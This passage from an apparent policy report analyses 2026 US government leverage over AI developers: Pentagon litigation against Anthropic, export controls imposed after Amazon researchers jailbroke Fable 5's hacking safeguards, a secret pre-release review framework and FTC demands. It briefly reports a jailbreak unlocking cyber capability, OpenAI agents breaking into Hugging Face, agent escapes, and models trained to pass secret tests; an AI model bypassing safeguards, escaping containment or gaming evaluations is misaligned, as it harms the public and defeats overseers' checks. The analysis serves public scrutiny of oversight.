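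Lin's finding about motive rested largely on the officials' own words. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk increased when Anthropic began to act in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Trump had called it "radical left". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She had made the same point in her March ruling, which Michael called "a disgrace". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote then that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude".

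The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also reasoned that although Anthropic may be unable to alter an installed model, it trains its values into each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.

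The majority also cited a recent incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. This left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when it was needed. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and according to Lin's order, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use.

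Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include an open contractual limit. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated a threat.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and it reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems and contracts. Lin's case also covered a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor. But on free speech, the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought it had acted because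 of the company's public criticism.

Henderson's worry about discretion is hard to dismiss. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If openly disclosed restrictions count as manipulation, a defence secretary could find a supply chain risk in almost any AI supplier and choose which to exclude. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and adds that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

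Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Huamani expected the government to fight Lin's final ruling too. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott.

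### How Fable 5 went offline

While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic prepared to release two new models. Mythos 5 was the more restricted, and Fable 5 was a version for general use with strong safeguards against hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the release planned for 9 June and that officials had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. The release came a week after the executive order on voluntary reviews.

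On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon's position was unusual because it is a major investor in Anthropic, sells it computing power and builds competing models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

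Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce now required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

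Reports give different dates for the models' return, partly because they came back in stages:

- **26 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it also let Anthropic's foreign employees use that model. Fable 5 stayed offline. MeriTalk dates Anthropic's announcement of this step to 27 June.
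- **30 June:** Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes the notice, in which the company promised to begin restoring access "tomorrow".
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The controls lasted 18 days. To end them, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose any malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce named these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its word or circumstances changed.

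These terms relate to safety, and a careful regulator might well ask for them. But the government used a secret about one model to obtain ongoing confidential information about that model and its successors, while keeping the original sanction available. Using informational leverage successfully can therefore make it easier to use again.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the administration's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak could unlock the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his account, export controls were a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

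Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had turned up a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any bypass. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

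Katie Moussouris, who heads the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Her expertise gives her opinion weight, though Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

Much of the disagreement is about what a small demonstration proves. An administration official told Axios that Mythos set a bar no other model had reached. If so, even a modest bypass could be alarming, because the next person to use it might get much more out of Mythos than the testers had. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were unremarkable, but not how far somebody could have pushed the technique. Anthropic's better evidence is that thousands of hours of testing had produced no general bypass, though most of that testing took place before the release. An independent body with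 access to the report and the model could have investigated the question within days, but the officials who imposed the sanction also judged the evidence.

A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic would have lost far less by pausing Fable for a few days than it eventually did. But by its own account it had heard only a verbal description of the problem, and pausing would have set a precedent for withdrawing a product without seeing the evidence.

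### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, whereas an agency usually has to propose a rule and invite comments before it can restrict something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never before used one so broadly.

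Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That regulation covers specific countries, such as China and Russia, but Commerce applied the order to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

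Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that one took place. An export normally means sending something abroad. The rules also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives neither, only the model's answer. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on Anthropic's servers.

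Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an answer as a release of the model's technology. It considers the objection that a foreign rival could copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. Export rules for ordinary software already deal with a similar problem. They count the release of source code, which programmers write and can read, as a deemed export. They exempt object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export.

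Commerce's own record also counts against it. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Companies have relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. Its supporters presumably believed Commerce did not already have that power.

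Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, nevertheless found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyber weapon might count as technology. The Harvard essay replies that Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items. That reply seems right. Commerce's case is stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights, but they were a tiny fraction of the people who lost access.

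Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order, which it said exceeded Commerce's powers and had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling has been reported. The end of the controls may have made the case moot, though Commerce's reserved right to restore them could give a judge reason to let it continue. The order's legality therefore remains unsettled, and officials can cite the order as a precedent in the meantime.

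### "Keeping companies in line"

In October Michael described export controls as a more general tool. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports on his interview with The Information, a technology news site. The interviewers asked whether such controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and Michael said yes. He said the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As proof that the government would act, he said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

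Michael was talking about cases where "a real issue" arises, and he did not propose to use export controls for political favours. But the remark matters more because he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, and is responsible for its relations with developers and for how they report incidents. He was thus recommending a sanction for companies that do not cooperate with the government. He had also written the memorandum behind the supply chain designation, and in the same interview he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. A developer with an embarrassing incident to report would have reason to wonder how he might use the information.

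### The six questions

| Question | Pentagon dispute | Export dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the information? | Everyone knew of Anthropic's limits, and the Pentagon used no secret test results | Amazon gave its report to officials in a position to impose a sanction |
| What law backed the sanction? | Two procurement statutes; Lin rejected the use of one, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the use of the other | A novel reading of export law |
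| Did the demand concern safety? | The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits that it defended on safety grounds | Yes, officials wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| Who else saw the evidence? | Two courts and, through them, the public | Anthropic and at least one expert it consulted |
| Could the company contest the decision? | Yes, and it won an injunction within a month | Barely, since it had 90 minutes before the order and no details |
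| Who held more power afterwards? | The Pentagon, unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the ruling | The executive, which gained a precedent and new reporting commitments |

Both disputes enlarged the executive's power, but the courts limited it only in the first. The Pentagon's measures produced an administrative record that Anthropic's lawyers could challenge in detail, whereas the June dispute involved a short letter without technical details. Bloomberg published it four days later, and House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for the letter's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jack Solutions. By then the models had been offline for almost a week.

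The demand with the better safety case did not have the stronger legal support. The June demand was a reasonable one to make of a developer, but officials backed it with doubtful law and evidence that few people could check. The Pentagon's demand would have removed a company's restrictions on surveillance and weapons, yet an appeals court found that a statute supported part of the sanction. A legislature that wanted government leverage to serve safety could not rely on either statute in its current form.

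In an essay on 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block a model when independent testing shows unacceptable risks, with safeguards against favouritism. Anthropic repeated this argument in its statement on the order. The company and the administration agreed that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous release, but disagreed about whether an official should be able to do so by private letter.

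Allied governments also lost independence. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum meant to prevent companies from cutting off AI systems that American forces depend on. A week later his administration cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

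### Retaliation or a security judgment?

In the Pentagon dispute, officials mostly did not act as if they feared sabotage by Anthropic, which is a reason to doubt their sincerity. Hegseth threatened to call the company essential to national security three days before he called it a threat. Michael kept negotiating after the formal designation. By April, White House officials were discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and news reports that Lin cited said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

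The Pentagon had a sincere reason to stop buying Claude. Even without considering Anthropic an enemy, it could worry about whether Claude would work in an emergency. But this reason applies only to the Pentagon's own contracts. It does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated civilian work. The most plausible reading is that a real disagreement over a contract ended in a reprisal.

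In June officials acted more as if they believed in the danger. The warning came from outside the government, and Amazon stood to lose as an investor if Anthropic suffered, although it could also gain as a competitor. Officials first asked for a fix or a withdrawal. They lifted the controls in return for security commitments and also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

Other facts suggest hostility, or at least carelessness. Officials who wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw had every reason to describe it, but by the company's account they did not do so in writing. The order restricted foreigners, although an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw, so its scope reflected the law officials had available more than the danger. Hegseth, who did not issue the order, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His reaction made it easier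 to see the June order as a continuation of the February dispute.

On balance, the June order looks like a sincere but hasty judgment about a company that officials already distrusted. Their motive may matter less to other developers than the example the order set. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the lasting effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House."

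## The voluntary US framework for reviewing new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The order describes a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Within the month, OpenAI had held back a model at the government's request, and critics were calling the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for government approval that no law requires.

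### What the order sets up

Technology companies appear to have softened the order before Trump signed it. He called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several prominent executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows 30.

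The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide what level of ability calls for special treatment. They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".
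2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model has reached that level. If so, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect its confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property.
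4. The developer and the government together choose these trusted partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure.

A final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

The order gives developers limited protection. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must then wait. The clause on licences restricts only what officials may do under section 3, so it did not stop Commerce from requiring a licence under export law ten days later. A developer also could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order states that it creates no rights against the government.

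The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service thought the process might catch dangerous abilities earlier, but warned that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Officials who get answers to such questions gain leverage from the information, even if they did not seek it.

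### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, before the framework existed. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and the White House had previewed the model's capabilities. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office, then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, so OpenAI's early cooperation had helped give them grounds for the request.

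OpenAI's own results suggest that the concern was reasonable but the danger was limited. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the strongest version was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its "Critical" level of cyber risk. It added that benchmarks cannot capture every way of misusing a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

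The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). The memo is better evidence of the government's role than OpenAI's statement, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate that role to his own staff.

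OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend networks. It called the preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the term "green light", saying in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

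Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The official was right that no law required permission, but OpenAI waited until it believed it had permission.

### Who gets new models first

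The first organisations to get a model that is good at hacking can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything similar, while their competitors have to wait. Until the summer, developers chose these organisations. Anthropic had shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both often included major business customers.

In July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over the choice of who gets access to frontier models. The report, republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. One said that future releases of this kind would need explicit government approval of each partner. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software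 flaws. According to one source, Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official again replied that all engagement was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases.

If the sources are right, the practice goes beyond the order. Under the order, developers and the government choose partners together, and the clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software flaws but has no role in choosing a developer's customers. The sources were anonymous, however, and the government has not released the documents that could show whether they are right.

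Foreign users had less access than American ones. When Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5 in late June, only American entities on a pre-approved list could use it, as The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* observed. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allied countries from the most powerful models.

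Some of the president's supporters objected to limiting access. David Sacks had defended the export controls on Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the restricted American models. Sacks said the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

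### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went over the final version with invited companies, including those three and Microsoft. The administration decided not to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what it contained. Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document. A month later they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

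Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is responsible for it. The framework has no process for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before its release, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

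Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were involved and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

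The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November.

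The withheld records include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). To withhold it, the government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government.

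These grounds look stronger for some parts of the document than for others. The order classified the hacking tests, so officials can plausibly withhold anything that would reveal them, but it did not classify the framework itself. The exemption for internal communications also fits poorly if this is the document that officials showed to companies on 4 August, because those companies are outside the government and have their own interest in what the rules say. A judge may have to decide whether officials can release the parts that do not describe the tests.

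### Is it a licence in practice?

Adam Conner makes the most detailed argument that the framework is a licensing system in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner is the liberal think tank's vice president for technology policy. He argues that the president now controls the standards a model must meet, who may use it early, and when the public gets it, as a licensing authority would. The order disclaimed any licence, but the action against Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request. In his view, OpenAI "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6 with that example in mind.

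In early June, Dean Ball predicted that the order would lead to compulsory approval. By 26 June, when he wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he considered the prediction confirmed. He added that literally nobody knew what a company had to do to get approved, and that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports him, since by the company's account, giving officials advance notice had not been enough.

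The p × L model shows why a developer might treat a request as an order even if it thinks punishment unlikely. Altman hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks after the preview. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI feared an eight-week export ban if it refused, and that a day lost to a ban would hurt it as much as a day lost to a voluntary delay. A 25% chance of a 56-day ban means an expected loss of 14 days, the same as the two-week wait. If OpenAI thought the chance was higher, waiting would have meant the smaller expected loss. An eight-week ban would have been a plausible fear, because the controls on Anthropic had already lasted almost two weeks with no announced end.

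A licensing law would normally set out the criteria for approval and let a rejected applicant appeal. Under the voluntary framework, the White House maintains that it neither grants nor requires permission, so a developer that wanted to challenge a refusal in court would first have to prove that the government had refused it permission.

Conner also describes how a president could abuse this power. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Or it could demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release.

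Conner presents these as hypotheticals and names no case of any of them happening. They show what the secrecy makes possible, and the first would be especially hard to detect because the government does not publish its list of partners. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

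"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. The term is less certain to fit the framework that followed, because the public does not know whether any developer has declined to take part or, if so, how officials responded.

### The case for the arrangement

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that by summer 2026 leading models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to worry security officials in several countries, and that developers cannot take back what an attacker has already learned from a model. Even some critics of the government's methods accept that companies should not decide alone how to release such models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* took this view of Mythos, but criticised the White House for intervening without a law or clear thresholds. Developers were also not neutral when they picked their own early users, since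 they could favour their best customers over a hospital or water company that needed protection more.

The delay was also short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, and about 20 companies could use it in the meantime. Thirty days of review is a third of what the May draft allowed. For a model that might help someone attack a hospital or a bank, a few weeks of extra testing is a reasonable delay if the testing can find problems and the developer fixes them. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, and the delay was useful if these made the model safer.

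There is good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer, and attackers could learn which abilities the government does not test for. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. But publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners, the deadlines for officials or the legal basis of the review would not help anyone cheat on the tests.

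The companies had also asked for some kind of government evaluation. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, and an OpenAI executive had promised to push for mandatory evaluations. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May, before the order. The industry therefore seems to have been at least partly willing to accept the review.

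The companies' consent was not entirely free, however. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". A developer can also ask for independent tests with clear thresholds without asking officials to approve its customers. OpenAI said it wanted "a repeatable process", which is nearly the opposite of case-by-case negotiation.

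### Who gained and who was left out

There is some evidence of corporate-state fusion, or at least of shared control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to shape rules that their smaller competitors cannot read. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that critics fear Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The roughly 20 preview partners did get a head start of almost two weeks with a new model. Amazon also gained some business because its Bedrock platform was one of the routes to the preview.

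The chipmaker Nvidia may also have got what it wanted. The framework leaves out open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Officials were completing the text at about the same time, though the timing alone does not prove that Huang influenced it. The exclusion is hard to explain on safety grounds alone, since nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, which if anything makes testing before release more important.

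Smaller developers, independent researchers and most of the public had no part in the process. Allied governments did not know how the framework would affect them. As late as October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Being left out spares a small developer the 30-day review. The main disadvantage is that the developer cannot prepare for rules it may face as its models improve, or object to them.

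There is much less evidence that the government protects the leading companies from competition. It delayed their best products while makers of open models, including Chinese ones, could release theirs without a review. It also appears to have taken some control over who their customers are, a choice the companies had valued enough to build programmes around. OpenAI complained publicly, which companies that benefit from a partnership seldom do. So far the executive has gained more from the arrangement than any developer has, and has done so without a statute. That fits executive aggrandizement better than fusion, although a later administration could use the same private meetings and unpublished lists to reward its friends.

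The known demands on OpenAI were for a smaller first release, more testing and a say over who took part, all of which had a plausible link to security. The accounts from Axios, Fortune and OpenAI describe no request for political favours or for changes to what the model says about politics. This is only weak evidence in the administration's favour, because an improper demand would probably have been made in the same private talks. OpenAI would also have had a strong reason not to mention it, since it will need the government's goodwill for its next model.

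## Investigations and lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission and California

The White House's review of new models depends on developers' cooperation, but other officials can compel companies to hand over information about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer protection, sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The FTC and the attorney general relied on general laws much older than frontier AI, so neither needed new powers.

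### What the FTC asked for

The FTC began its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in therefore probably did not prompt the investigation.

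Each demand is more than 50 pages long. The contents are known only through an unnamed source in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), who said the FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

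The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. If a company advertises secure testing while its internal records show repeated escapes, investigators can establish deception by comparing its marketing materials with its incident reports, which is presumably why they asked for both. Unfairness is harder to prove in AI safety cases, partly because the victims of an escaped agent may not be the developer's customers.

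The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It typically negotiates a consent order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. A company can end an investigation by accepting this long supervision, and officials have wide discretion over the terms. But the FTC has to publish a proposed order for comment, so an unrelated demand would be hard to hide in one.

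### Secret files and the right to object

Congress made the FTC's investigative files confidential, mainly to protect the companies that supply them. The public cannot get them through freedom-of-information requests, and only authorised FTC officers and employees may examine them without the company's consent. But committees of Congress can obtain the files, and the FTC can use them in court or share them with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential.

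A company that objects to a demand must first ask the FTC, normally within 20 days, to narrow or withdraw it. The petition becomes public, apart from confidential details. If the FTC refuses, the company can still decline to comply, because the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands if the agency has authority over the subject, the request is reasonably specific and the information is relevant.

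A developer can thus get a hearing before it hands over any documents, whereas Anthropic did not get one before the export controls in June. But the hearing covers only whether the company must produce the documents, so winning does not clear the company of wrongdoing.

### The president's control over the FTC

For about 90 years, the FTC's leaders had some protection from the president. Congress gave the agency five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their "continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

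Slaughter sued and lost. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the limit on removal was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning in three steps:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president.
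2. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court.
3. The president must therefore be able to remove the people who run it at will.

Chief Justice John Roberts also gave a democratic reason for the ruling. He wrote that officials are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Palmer Luckey's argument for elected control of the military is similar, and secrecy weakens both in the same way. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling leaves a president with "far greater power than ever before", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

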